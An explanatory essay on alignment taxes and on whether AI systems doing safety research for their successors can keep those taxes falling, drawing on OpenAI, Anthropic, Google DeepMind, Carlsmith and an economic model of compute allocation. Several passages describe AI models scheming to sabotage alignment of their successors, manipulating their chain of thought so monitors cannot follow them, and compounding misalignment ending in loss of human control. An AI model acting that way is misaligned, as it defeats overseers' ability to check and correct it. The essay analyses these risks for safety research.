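# Can AI-automated safety research keep alignment taxes falling as AI grows more capable?

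## What an alignment tax is and why it matters in a race

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to build a safe artificial intelligence (AI) system instead of the best unsafe one. The term comes from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and some writers say "safety tax" instead. Its size matters because companies and countries compete to build the most capable AI. When the tax is large, a developer that builds safe systems can lose ground to one that does not. If safe systems were as good, as cheap and as quick to build as unsafe ones, even a careless developer would have little reason to build an unsafe one.

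Today's AI models are computer programs that learn from data in a process called training, which usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines its abilities and behaviour, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. Both stages take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A model can also work as an AI agent, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight,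 using tools, creating files or acting on the web.

A developer at the frontier (the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time) can use its compute to serve customers, do capability research, or do safety research. Capability research makes AI systems more able, and safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. A chip running a safety experiment is unavailable for the other two uses, and this lost capacity makes up much of the alignment tax.

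The researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its usual form in a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the first recorded use of the term to that talk, though Christiano credited the notion to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax was the gap between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." The *alignment tax* page on the discussion forum LessWrong describes two extremes. If there is no tax, aligning a system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. The maximum tax means losing all of the system's performance by aligning it.

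Real alignment taxes fall between these extremes, and the size of a tax means little unless we know the level of safety it achieves. Getting a model to misbehave on fewer than one test question in a hundred may require only a small tax, while getting below one in a million may require a prohibitively large one. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore sets a maximum rate of violations as its safety target, then measures how much capability the model loses in reaching it.

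### Lower performance, higher cost, later release

Jan Leike gave the most useful breakdown of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His categories have held up better than his numbers, which concern GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

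Lower performance is the easiest form to picture. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the benchmark score before safety training minus the score after, so a model that falls from 80 to 77 has paid three points. But nobody can price a benchmark point. Leike suggests asking instead how much extra compute the safe model needs, when it runs, to win back the lost performance. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the extra compute comes to 30%. (Leike puts this case at 40%, which also counts the one answer that any model would have to give.)

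This form of the tax can be negative. People who compared answers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Training the model to do what users wanted had made it more useful than a more than hundredfold increase in size did. Leike warns that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, and a model is a worse product for people whose legitimate requests it refuses.

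Development cost covers researchers' time, compute for alignment training and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this effort did not depend on the model's size, so in principle it would be a smaller share of a larger model's development cost, although Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning their larger models.

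The third form is delay. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a sufficiently aligned product, but by the time Leike wrote, it could do the same job in three by reusing data and code. Yudkowsky had earlier made a bolder claim in *Aligning adds time*. He predicted that a responsible project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner but has the same ideas and computing resources. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. He argues largely by analogy with space probes, hospital equipment and secure operating systems, which need extra review and testing at every step because they must not fail even once. The analogy is weak for a chatbot that its maker can patch next week, but much stronger for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

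A safety approach can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* draws a parallel distinction between performance, cost and date. It rates the idea of training AI systems to hold human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but slow to get working. Developers can also trade one form of the tax for another, for example by hiring more people to shorten a delay. A single measure is therefore useful, and the formal arguments about the tax mostly use the required safety share, which is the fraction of compute that must go to safety research to keep risk at a chosen level.

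### The tax on a given capability and the tax at the frontier

Leike himself explains why OpenAI's drop from nine months to three may not continue with more capable models. The drop concerns models of roughly the same ability. He writes that at some point the same techniques stop working on more capable models, especially once the models do tasks so hard that people struggle to judge the results. For example, raters who can tell a good summary from a bad one may not be able to tell whether ten thousand lines of code contain a subtle flaw.

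People can easily confuse two trends in the alignment tax. The tax may fall over time for systems of a fixed capability, yet rise for the newest system from one generation to the next. Suppose this year's best model carries a tax of 5%. Two years from now, developers may be able to make a model of the same ability safe for a tax of 1%, while the best model of that day needs 15%. Someone who tracks only models of this year's ability will report that alignment taxes have fallen by four fifths, although the tax on the best model has tripled.

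In a race, the second figure is the one that matters, because developers compete with their newest systems. A customer or government that wants the best system available won't accept a perfectly safe version of a two-year-old model instead. The newest systems also bring any dangers that earlier ones were too weak to pose.

Whether the frontier tax rises or falls depends on what kind of problem safety is. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* contrasts two kinds. Engineers solved the problem of noisy signals with error-correcting codes, which keep working with little overhead however much traffic the network carries. Computer security has never had such a solution, because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. Cotton-Barratt thinks most cases are a mixture, in which the tax rises to a peak and later settles at a lower level. If AI is like that, the peak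 matters more than the average tax, because developers have to get past the peak before the tax falls. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* addresses a similar question with an exponent, α, that describes how the burden of alignment grows with the model. If α is below 1, the relative burden shrinks as models scale up. Near 1, alignment keeps pace, and above 1 the shortfall grows without limit.

A small formula shows how steep the climb could be. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the safety that a developer achieves as

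s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, X is the compute it uses for safety, and p is the performance of its system. A measures how productive that compute is. The exponent α (a different quantity from the α above) sets how well safety scales with compute, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If α = 0.5 and θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster, for example from 100 to 1 to 50 to 1, and the developer needs four times as much safety compute to restore them. If θ were zero, it would need no extra safety compute. These values are illustrative, not measured. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

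In that formula A is a constant, so a developer gets the same return on safety compute whether its predecessors studied the problem for ten years or ignored it. In this sense the tax is fixed. But real research is cumulative. Once someone has found a reliable way to detect a kind of failure, the next developer can use the method without rediscovering it. If earlier work had doubled A in the example above, the developer could double performance at the same odds with no additional safety compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that accumulates and lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet.

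On this view, the tax a developer faces today depends partly on how much safety research it and others did years ago. If the industry neglects that research while its systems are weak, it will face a higher tax when they become dangerous, perhaps just when developers are least able to accept a delay. Investing early may shrink the tax before the stakes rise.

### Why competitors pay too little

A developer pays for its own safety work, while the harm from an accident falls mostly on other people. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of damage, $50 billion of it to the company responsible, and $2 billion of safety work would lower its probability by one percentage point. That work would reduce expected damage by $10 billion, but the company's share of that reduction is only $0.5 billion, so a company that counts only its own losses would not spend the $2 billion. Economists call this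 a market failure, and Bengio and colleagues describe AI developers' incentives in those terms.

Competition makes it worse, because the $2 billion comes out of the budget for the next model, and rivals who did not spend it may release theirs first. The careful developer also remains exposed to its rivals' accidents, so its spending provides only part of the safety it wants. Each company can reason this way correctly, and all of them can still end up with more risk than any of them would have chosen. Formal models of such races go back decades, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar result. Companies have a similar reason to underinvest in research that lowers everyone's tax, since a company that publishes a safety method has paid for something its competitors get free.

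Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models, because their customers can easily switch. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. He concedes that the products also differed in other ways, so the case illustrates the worry but is weak evidence for it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) assumes the same pressure when it says that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to general capabilities.

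The market rewards some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not collect the full benefit. These results concern harms such as toxicity and misinformation, which customers can notice and hold against a product. Customers have much less evidence for judging a small chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

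Another reply is that a large tax need not apply to every task. An EA Forum post, *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, proposes reserving expensive, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If safe handling costs ten times as much and applies to one task in a hundred, the total cost rises by only 9%. But someone has to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, and the saving disappears if danger can arise in ordinary-looking work.

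According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page, Christiano saw two broad ways to deal with the tax: get developers to accept it, through persuasion or binding agreements between competitors, or reduce it. Many AI developers now hope to reduce it by having AI agents do the safety research. Each generation of AI would help make the next one safe, quickly enough that the tax at the frontier falls even as systems grow more capable. Competitors would then have less and less reason to skimp on safety.

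## How AI would do the safety research for its successors

Suppose a developer has tested an AI model, A, at length and trusts it. The developer has also trained a slightly more capable model, B, but doesn't yet know whether B will reliably do what people intend. Under the plan AI companies now discuss, the developer has many copies of A work on B. These copies read the research literature, propose ways of training B, test them on early versions of B and analyse the results. An AI agent that does all this with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher.

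People then assess the results with help from AI models. They search for situations in which B misbehaves and examine its internals for signs of trouble. They also check that their tests would catch a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If B fails, the copies of A go back to work. If B passes, the developer deploys it, and it helps align an even more capable model, C.

A is the only model that people have to align largely by themselves. C may be harder to align than B was, but the developer can now use B, which is a better researcher than A. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried one round of this process. Its paper *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that a weaker Claude model fixed alignment failures in an early version of a stronger one.

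Using each generation of AI to do the safety research for the next could lower the alignment tax by replacing scarce experts with compute. A company would then get more safety research for the same money whenever its AIs became better researchers.

### From a minimal product to a disbanded team

Leike made an influential early case for the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing. Leike's was an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning better systems. He argued that people might not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment unaided, so they should aim for a system that could help them find one.

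Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one. A person could therefore pick the best of a hundred, or even a million, ideas from a model. He thought the safety requirements were modest too. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

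Leike pointed out that if people could not judge alignment proposals even with AI assistance, they could not judge human proposals either. That is true, but the number of proposals also matters. Researchers who receive twenty proposals a year can argue about each for weeks, which they could not do if AI produced a million.

Leike conceded that much of the daily work in alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that can do alignment research can probably do machine-learning research too, and it might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He expected developers to automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case his project would not change the overall pace. One alignment researcher commented under the post that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing it oneself, but that people still needed to do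 alignment research in advance because delegation could fail in many ways.

OpenAI, where Leike then worked, adopted the same aim. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), it said its goal was a system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems." It did not promise a method that would work on AI of any ability. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* describes the plan as building AI assistants that are better than people at alignment research, using them to speed up that research, and then using them to build and align more powerful assistants. The critique lists six steps that must all succeed, beginning with language models that can help with alignment research at all.

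OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a project to put the idea into practice. A team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured. The team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at great scale to "iteratively align superintelligence." The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* explained this phrase to mean that the first automated researcher could align a somewhat more capable system, which could align a more capable one again, and so on.

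OpenAI split the work on the first automated researcher into training, validation and stress-testing. Because people cannot reliably judge answers to very hard questions, AI systems would help them provide the training signal. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose to confirm that its methods caught the worst cases. OpenAI required any solution to include evidence and arguments that would convince other machine-learning and safety researchers.

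The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little compute into controlling systems much smarter than people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, its president, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

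The team ended before anyone had an automated researcher to try, so it never tested whether the loop can work. Its end does show how easily the loop can lose funding inside a company with products to ship. Leike went to Anthropic, where his team began working on how to align an automated alignment researcher.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now propose

OpenAI still holds that it will need AI systems to iterate alongside its researchers to make sufficient progress on alignment (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). By September 2026, it judged that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that such a researcher "can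 also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

The word "also" reflects a change since 2023, when OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an alignment researcher. OpenAI is now building a general AI researcher that could do alignment among other jobs. Managers will therefore decide each month how much of its time goes to safety and how much to making AI more capable. OpenAI says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. It also says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system.

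Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, is more worried about checking the AI's work. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Pachocki wants automated research to produce such theories and to build a safety case for each more capable system, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. But OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. If this continues, people will no longer be able to tell what the AI researchers are doing just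 as those researchers become most useful.

Anthropic wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors." It had already warned in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that the bottleneck could move from generating ideas to evaluating them, and that models might eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes two possible outcomes if AI designs its own successors. In one, models might find alignment solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they can't. In the other, the rare misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Anthropic admits that it may be impossible to build tools for detecting which of these is happening. It wants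 the world to have the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research can catch up.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has committed itself least to automating safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that AI may have to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates, because people would have very little time to notice and fix problems. Building an AI system that does safety research is not the main aim of their approach, but they say developers could specialise the approach for that purpose. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company contrasts its approach with OpenAI's strategy and treats automation as a supporting tool.

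In practice the difference may be smaller. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their Google DeepMind team now works on aligning current Gemini models. The team used to avoid this work because it considered current models a poor guide to future risks. One reason for the change is that the work should carry over to the systems that will greatly accelerate AI research, since today's models are probably similar enough to them. Another is that near-future Gemini models might drive that research themselves. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, add that their typical target is a system with roughly human intelligence whose speed and other advantages let it accelerate progress dramatically. This closely resembles the first automated researcher in OpenAI's 2023 plan.

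### Two feedback loops and a limited window

In his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains what the loop has to achieve by comparing a developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The frontier is the capability level of the most capable system the developer has built, and the range covers every level it knows how to make safe. As long as the frontier stays within the range, the developer can control what it builds.

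Two feedback loops move these levels. In the capability loop, better AI does better research on making AI more capable, which raises the frontier. In the safety loop, AI that people can safely use does research that extends the safety range, and people can then safely use better AI to extend the range further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

Speeding up both loops equally is not enough. Suppose the frontier is at 50 on some scale and rises by five points a month, while the safety range is at 60 and rises by three. The frontier overtakes the range in five months, or in two and a half if AI doubles both speeds.

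A developer that holds back its next model also goes without that model's help on safety, so the safety loop has to run on the AI it already has. Carlsmith suggests that, besides doing alignment research, AI could secure computer systems against rogue models, forecast risks, and help rival developers negotiate and verify agreements to slow down.

One commenter on the essay objected that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that everyone's survival depends on all of them. The commenter also asked whether the range means what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or what it would manage in practice. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately chosen a simple model. But the second point matters for the alignment tax, because a company that knows how to make a system safe but won't accept the tax is no safer than one that doesn't know how.

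Carlsmith thinks the best time for this work is a window he calls the "sweet spot," when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would widen the window. If developers can slow down for only a limited time, he suggests they may do best to do it during this window. If they paused earlier, they would not have much help from AI, and if they waited until later, they would be working with systems that could already take control.

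Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a window in which AI is useful enough for safety research but not yet dangerous. AI might become dangerous first, or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the window in a few weeks. Developers might also fail to get good safety research out of capable systems. He grants that people are right to distrust a developer that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment. In what he calls the "spicy zone" beyond the window, AI systems could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Automated safety research could continue there, but only if earlier rounds had given the systems trustworthy motives.

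Carlsmith nonetheless thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help now, because sustained global pauses look hard to achieve and human researchers are few and slow compared with the AI that will be advancing capabilities. In a longer essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he concludes that "we have a real shot" at doing so, though failure is plausible. He would begin by automating empirical research, which tests ideas with experiments. The results could then help automate conceptual research, such as arguments about risks from systems nobody has built yet.

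Some critics deny that there is a safety loop comparable to the capability loop, in which research that makes AI smarter produces smarter researchers for the next round. They say a safety result only lets people use those researchers, without making them any smarter. They also see no reason why AI should be more useful for safety than for capabilities, or why there should be less safety work to do, and commercial incentives favour capabilities. On this view, each advance in AI leaves safety further behind, and only a halt or a pause would let it catch up.

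Defenders of the loop reply that safety research may not need an equal share of the work. If AI researchers matched top human experts, ran at 50 times human speed and supplied three million researcher-years of work a year, a developer that gave a fifth of this work to safety would get 100,000 researcher-years in two months. That is as much work as 12,000 experts would do in more than eight years. These inputs are very uncertain guesses, but the total is so large that the developer would probably succeed unless AI advanced extremely fast, alignment proved extremely hard, or the research needed more compute for experiments than the developer could spare.

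The reply depends on these researchers already trying hard to do good work even where nobody can check it. Critics answer that alignment research is supposed to achieve exactly that. So the two sides disagree mainly about the first highly capable AI researcher. If people can align that one, the critics' case against the later rounds becomes much weaker.

### Five premises, and ten steps in a row

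The loop rests on five premises: a trustworthy first model, small steps between generations, results that someone can check, enough compute, and enough time.

Leike's argument makes the first premise look modest, since his minimal system doesn't have to be fully aligned. Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, think the plan has its steps in the wrong order, because people must achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. They complain that iterative alignment "never pays the cost of alignment." That objection seems too strong for a weak model in a closed environment, which can suggest a useful experiment without being able to do much harm. It is stronger against a model that does most of the research itself. If that model were scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, it could deliberately spoil the work meant to align its successor.

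Small steps in capability matter because people learn from one generation of AI what to expect of the next. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. If AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they expect developers would fail to foresee some major problem. Their assumption limits the size of each step but not how quickly steps follow one another, so ten small steps in a year would satisfy it even if nobody had time to study the results of each.

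People must also be able to tell good safety research from bad, or the loop will pass on unnoticed mistakes. Compute is a more ordinary constraint, but OpenAI's experience shows that it can run short early. Time depends on the other four. Carlsmith worries that AI might learn to automate capability research well before it can do much for safety, in which case time could run out before the safety loop had properly begun.

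Even if all five premises hold, the loop has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose it takes ten steps to get from the first trusted model to a superintelligent one. Each step has a 99% chance of producing a well-aligned successor, and failures are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. A developer that wanted 99% for the whole chain would need about 99.9% at every step. Dividing the journey into smaller steps doesn't automatically help. Twenty steps at 99% each give only 82%, so a developer that halves the size of its steps must also roughly halve the chance of failure at each one just to stay at 90%.

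The failures may not be independent, though, because every generation might depend on the same training method and the same tests. All ten steps could then succeed or fail together, depending on whether the method has a hidden flaw. In the extreme case where failures always coincide, the whole chain is as reliable as one step, or 99%. But passing the same tests ten times would then be little more reassuring than passing them once, since a flaw that went undetected the first time would probably go undetected again.

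Failures can also compound, as Anthropic fears. A model with a slight defect may do slightly worse research on its successor, which inherits the defect or acquires a larger one. Each step may also be harder than the last, as models move further beyond what people can check. If the chance of success starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point with each generation, it is still 90% at the tenth, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 57%.

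However, the calculation assumes that every failure is final, and many won't be. A developer that spots a badly aligned model can retrain it or return to the previous one, and a later AI researcher may find a mistake that earlier ones missed. A failure breaks the chain when the flawed model helps shape its successors before anyone discovers the problem.

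## The condition under which the tax falls

Safety can still fall behind when both of Carlsmith's loops speed up, so how the alignment tax changes depends on their relative speeds. In 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a mathematical model of both speeds. He uses it in several papers, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains it most fully. The model covers the takeoff period, from when AI automates coding to when it beats top human experts at nearly everything. During this period, one developer divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The developer risks a catastrophe, which the model defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

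### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Gan measures capability with an index, F, which is 0 at the start of the takeoff period and 1 at the end. It rises at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute and x, the research share, is the fraction spent on capability research, so capability research gets xK. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is research productivity, the progress a given amount of compute produces when the developer's best model has capability F. This term represents AI speeding up AI research, and in Gan's scenario it rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

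Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s)

Here s is the fraction of compute that goes to safety research. The safety yield, σ(F), is the knowledge gained per month when s is at its usual level, which Gan sets at 5%. (As *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reports, Anthropic put about 6% of its research compute into safety in one week of 2026, which is a smaller fraction of all its compute.) The learning multiplier, y(s), shows how much faster or slower knowledge grows at other shares. Gan uses

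y(s) = ½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05)

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying models already in use. The second half stands for learning that needs compute and has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and putting all compute into safety research makes it 2.7 times as fast.

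The two stocks together determine the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in the world. Each month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other term in the brackets is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a developer takes twice as long to make the same gains, its exposure to state hazard doubles while its exposure to step hazard stays the same, ignoring any safety knowledge it gains in the extra time.

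Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves them for the current model and every later one. Gan's yield is 0.086 a month, so a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes about 64%.

### How much compute safety needs

The derivation below finds the share of compute a developer must devote to safety research to keep the hazard from rising further once it reaches a chosen ceiling. Gan's papers give no formula for this share. The derivation is not his, but it uses only his equations.

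Leave out step hazard for the moment, so that the hazard is h(F) · e^(−S). Write h′/h for the proportional increase in state hazard per unit of capability. As capability advances, h(F) grows each month by the proportion (h′/h) · dF/dt. Safety knowledge meanwhile shrinks the hazard by the proportion dS/dt. The hazard stays level when the two cancel out:

σ(F) · y(s) = (h′/h) · dF/dt

The left side is the safety knowledge the developer produces each month, and the right side is the amount it needs. The value of s that makes them equal is the required safety share. With Gan's learning multiplier, it is

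s = 0.05 · (2y − 1)²

where y is the multiplier the developer needs. A developer that can get by with its usual speed of learning needs a safety share of 5%. To learn twice as fast it needs 45%. If half the usual speed is enough, it needs no dedicated safety compute at all.

Now suppose that h′/h is constant, so that each unit of capability multiplies the unprotected danger by the same factor. The required safety share then falls only if the safety yield grows faster than the pace of capability. Since the pace depends on both research productivity and compute, the condition is

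growth of σ > growth of φ + ε · growth of xK

where growth means the percentage increase per month. AI that makes safety research and capability research more productive by the same factor doesn't meet this condition as long as capability research is also getting more compute. The tax keeps rising, only more slowly than it would if AI had helped capability research alone.

On Gan's full-speed path, which the developer follows if nothing slows it down, step hazard equals state hazard at every date. Leaving out step hazard therefore halves the total hazard but doesn't change how fast it grows. If each step in capability stayed equally dangerous, step hazard would rise in proportion to the pace of those steps, and a developer that was speeding up would have to offset that rise too.

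### A 28-fold increase in pace

In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold. Because ε is ½, this multiplies research capacity by √8, or about 2.8. Research productivity also rises tenfold, so capability advances about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

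Suppose a 5% safety share is just enough to hold the hazard level steady at the start, and the yield never changes. By the end, the developer would have to learn 28 times as fast to keep it steady. Giving safety all the compute outside capability research, a 50% share, would only about double the pace of learning, since y(0.5) is about 2.1. The required pace passes that limit after about seven months, when capability has covered only 13% of its range. From then on, the tax takes more compute than the developer can spare, even if it stops serving customers, so it must either accept a rising hazard or slow its capability research.

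Diminishing returns are not the main reason for this. Raising safety compute from 5% to 50% is a tenfold increase, so even if all learning depended on compute and returns never diminished, learning would rise only tenfold, far short of 28.

The table shows that a rising yield changes the result, assuming that the yield grows by the same percentage with each equal gain in capability and that capability research keeps its 50% share.

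| Rise in safety yield over the takeoff period | Learning multiplier needed at the end | Required safety share, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | Passes 50% after about 7 months |
| 5-fold | 5.7 | Passes 50% after about 10 months |
| 10-fold | 2.8 | Passes 50% after about 13 months |
| 28-fold | 1 | Rises to 19% around month 13, then returns to 5% |
| 50-fold | 0.57 | Rises to 12% around month 10, then falls to about 0.1% |

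Even a fivefold rise in the yield delays the point at which the tax exceeds the available compute by only about three months. A tenfold rise, which matches what AI does for research productivity in the scenario, is also too small. The yield must rise at least about 14-fold to keep the tax within the available compute throughout, and at the worst point the tax still takes nearly all the compute that would otherwise serve customers.

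Even when the yield rises 28-fold or 50-fold, the tax rises before it falls, as Cotton-Barratt expected for many safety problems. Compute grows from the first month, but capability grows slowly at first and covers only about 30% of its range in the first year, so a yield that depends on capability rises late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows a similar delay. When Gan lets the yield triple over the 18-month takeoff, the developer ends with only 37% more safety knowledge than under a constant yield, because the yield stays low for most of that period.

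A developer that can't hold the hazard level steady still gains from a higher alignment tax. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share of compute from 5% to about 15% throughout, with customers bearing the whole loss, lowers that chance to 58%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. For the same loss to customers, a developer can lower the chance to 51% by starting with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapering to 5% by the time capability is halfway. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger, and because customers lose less when the models are weak and compute is scarce.

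### Two assumptions that change the threshold

Total compute, K, appears in the equation for capability but not in the one for safety knowledge. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows at a rate that depends on safety research's share of compute, so a developer that keeps that share at 5% while its total compute grows eightfold learns no faster than before. This assumption may be reasonable when a fixed group of people has to think up the experiments. It is harder to defend once AI agents do the research, because more compute then means more researchers.

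One of Gan's variants lets the part of safety learning that uses compute grow with the square root of the developer's total compute. With a tenfold rise in the yield, the required safety share would then climb from 5% to about 14% by the end, instead of becoming impossible to meet. Returning it to 5% would take about a 15-fold rise, compared with 28-fold in the main scenario. More than a tenfold rise is needed because half of the learning in Gan's formula doesn't use dedicated compute, so it doesn't benefit from the growth. If all of it used dedicated compute, a tenfold rise would be exactly enough, and the outcome would depend on whether AI helps safety research more than it helps capability research.

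The other assumption is that h′/h is constant, but it isn't for the hazard Gan uses. His unprotected state hazard rises from 0.00235 a month to 2.82, a 1,200-fold increase, and his formulas imply that h′/h falls from about 16 at the start to about 5 at the end. As the models improve, each unit of capability adds proportionally less danger, which offsets much of the increase in pace. The safety knowledge the developer needs each month then grows about ninefold over the takeoff, so if the yield rose more than ninefold, the required safety share would be lower at the end than at the start.

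That sounds much easier, but the starting point is also worse. Holding the hazard at its initial level from the first day would take 66% of all compute, more than the developer has left after capability research. In practice the developer wouldn't try, because the initial hazard is tiny and could rise for months before it reached any sensible ceiling. Neither threshold should be read as a forecast, because Gan chose the shape of h(F) rather than deriving it from observations of dangerous models. He set it so that the whole takeoff period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months.

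### What could raise or lower the yield

AI labour is the most direct way to raise the yield, because it fits much more work into a month of safety research. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan replies that this argument provides no number a regulator could rely on. The same labour also raises φ, so it lowers the tax only if it helps safety research enough to offset both that rise and the growth in capability compute.

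Studying more capable models could help safety research in a way that has no direct equivalent in capability research, because some failures may not appear in weaker models. Researchers can't learn much about detecting deception from a model that can't plan it, and a method tested only on such a model might protect against the wrong thing. This is one reason to expect safety research to become more productive near the end of the takeoff period, but researchers would then have little time left to use their best evidence.

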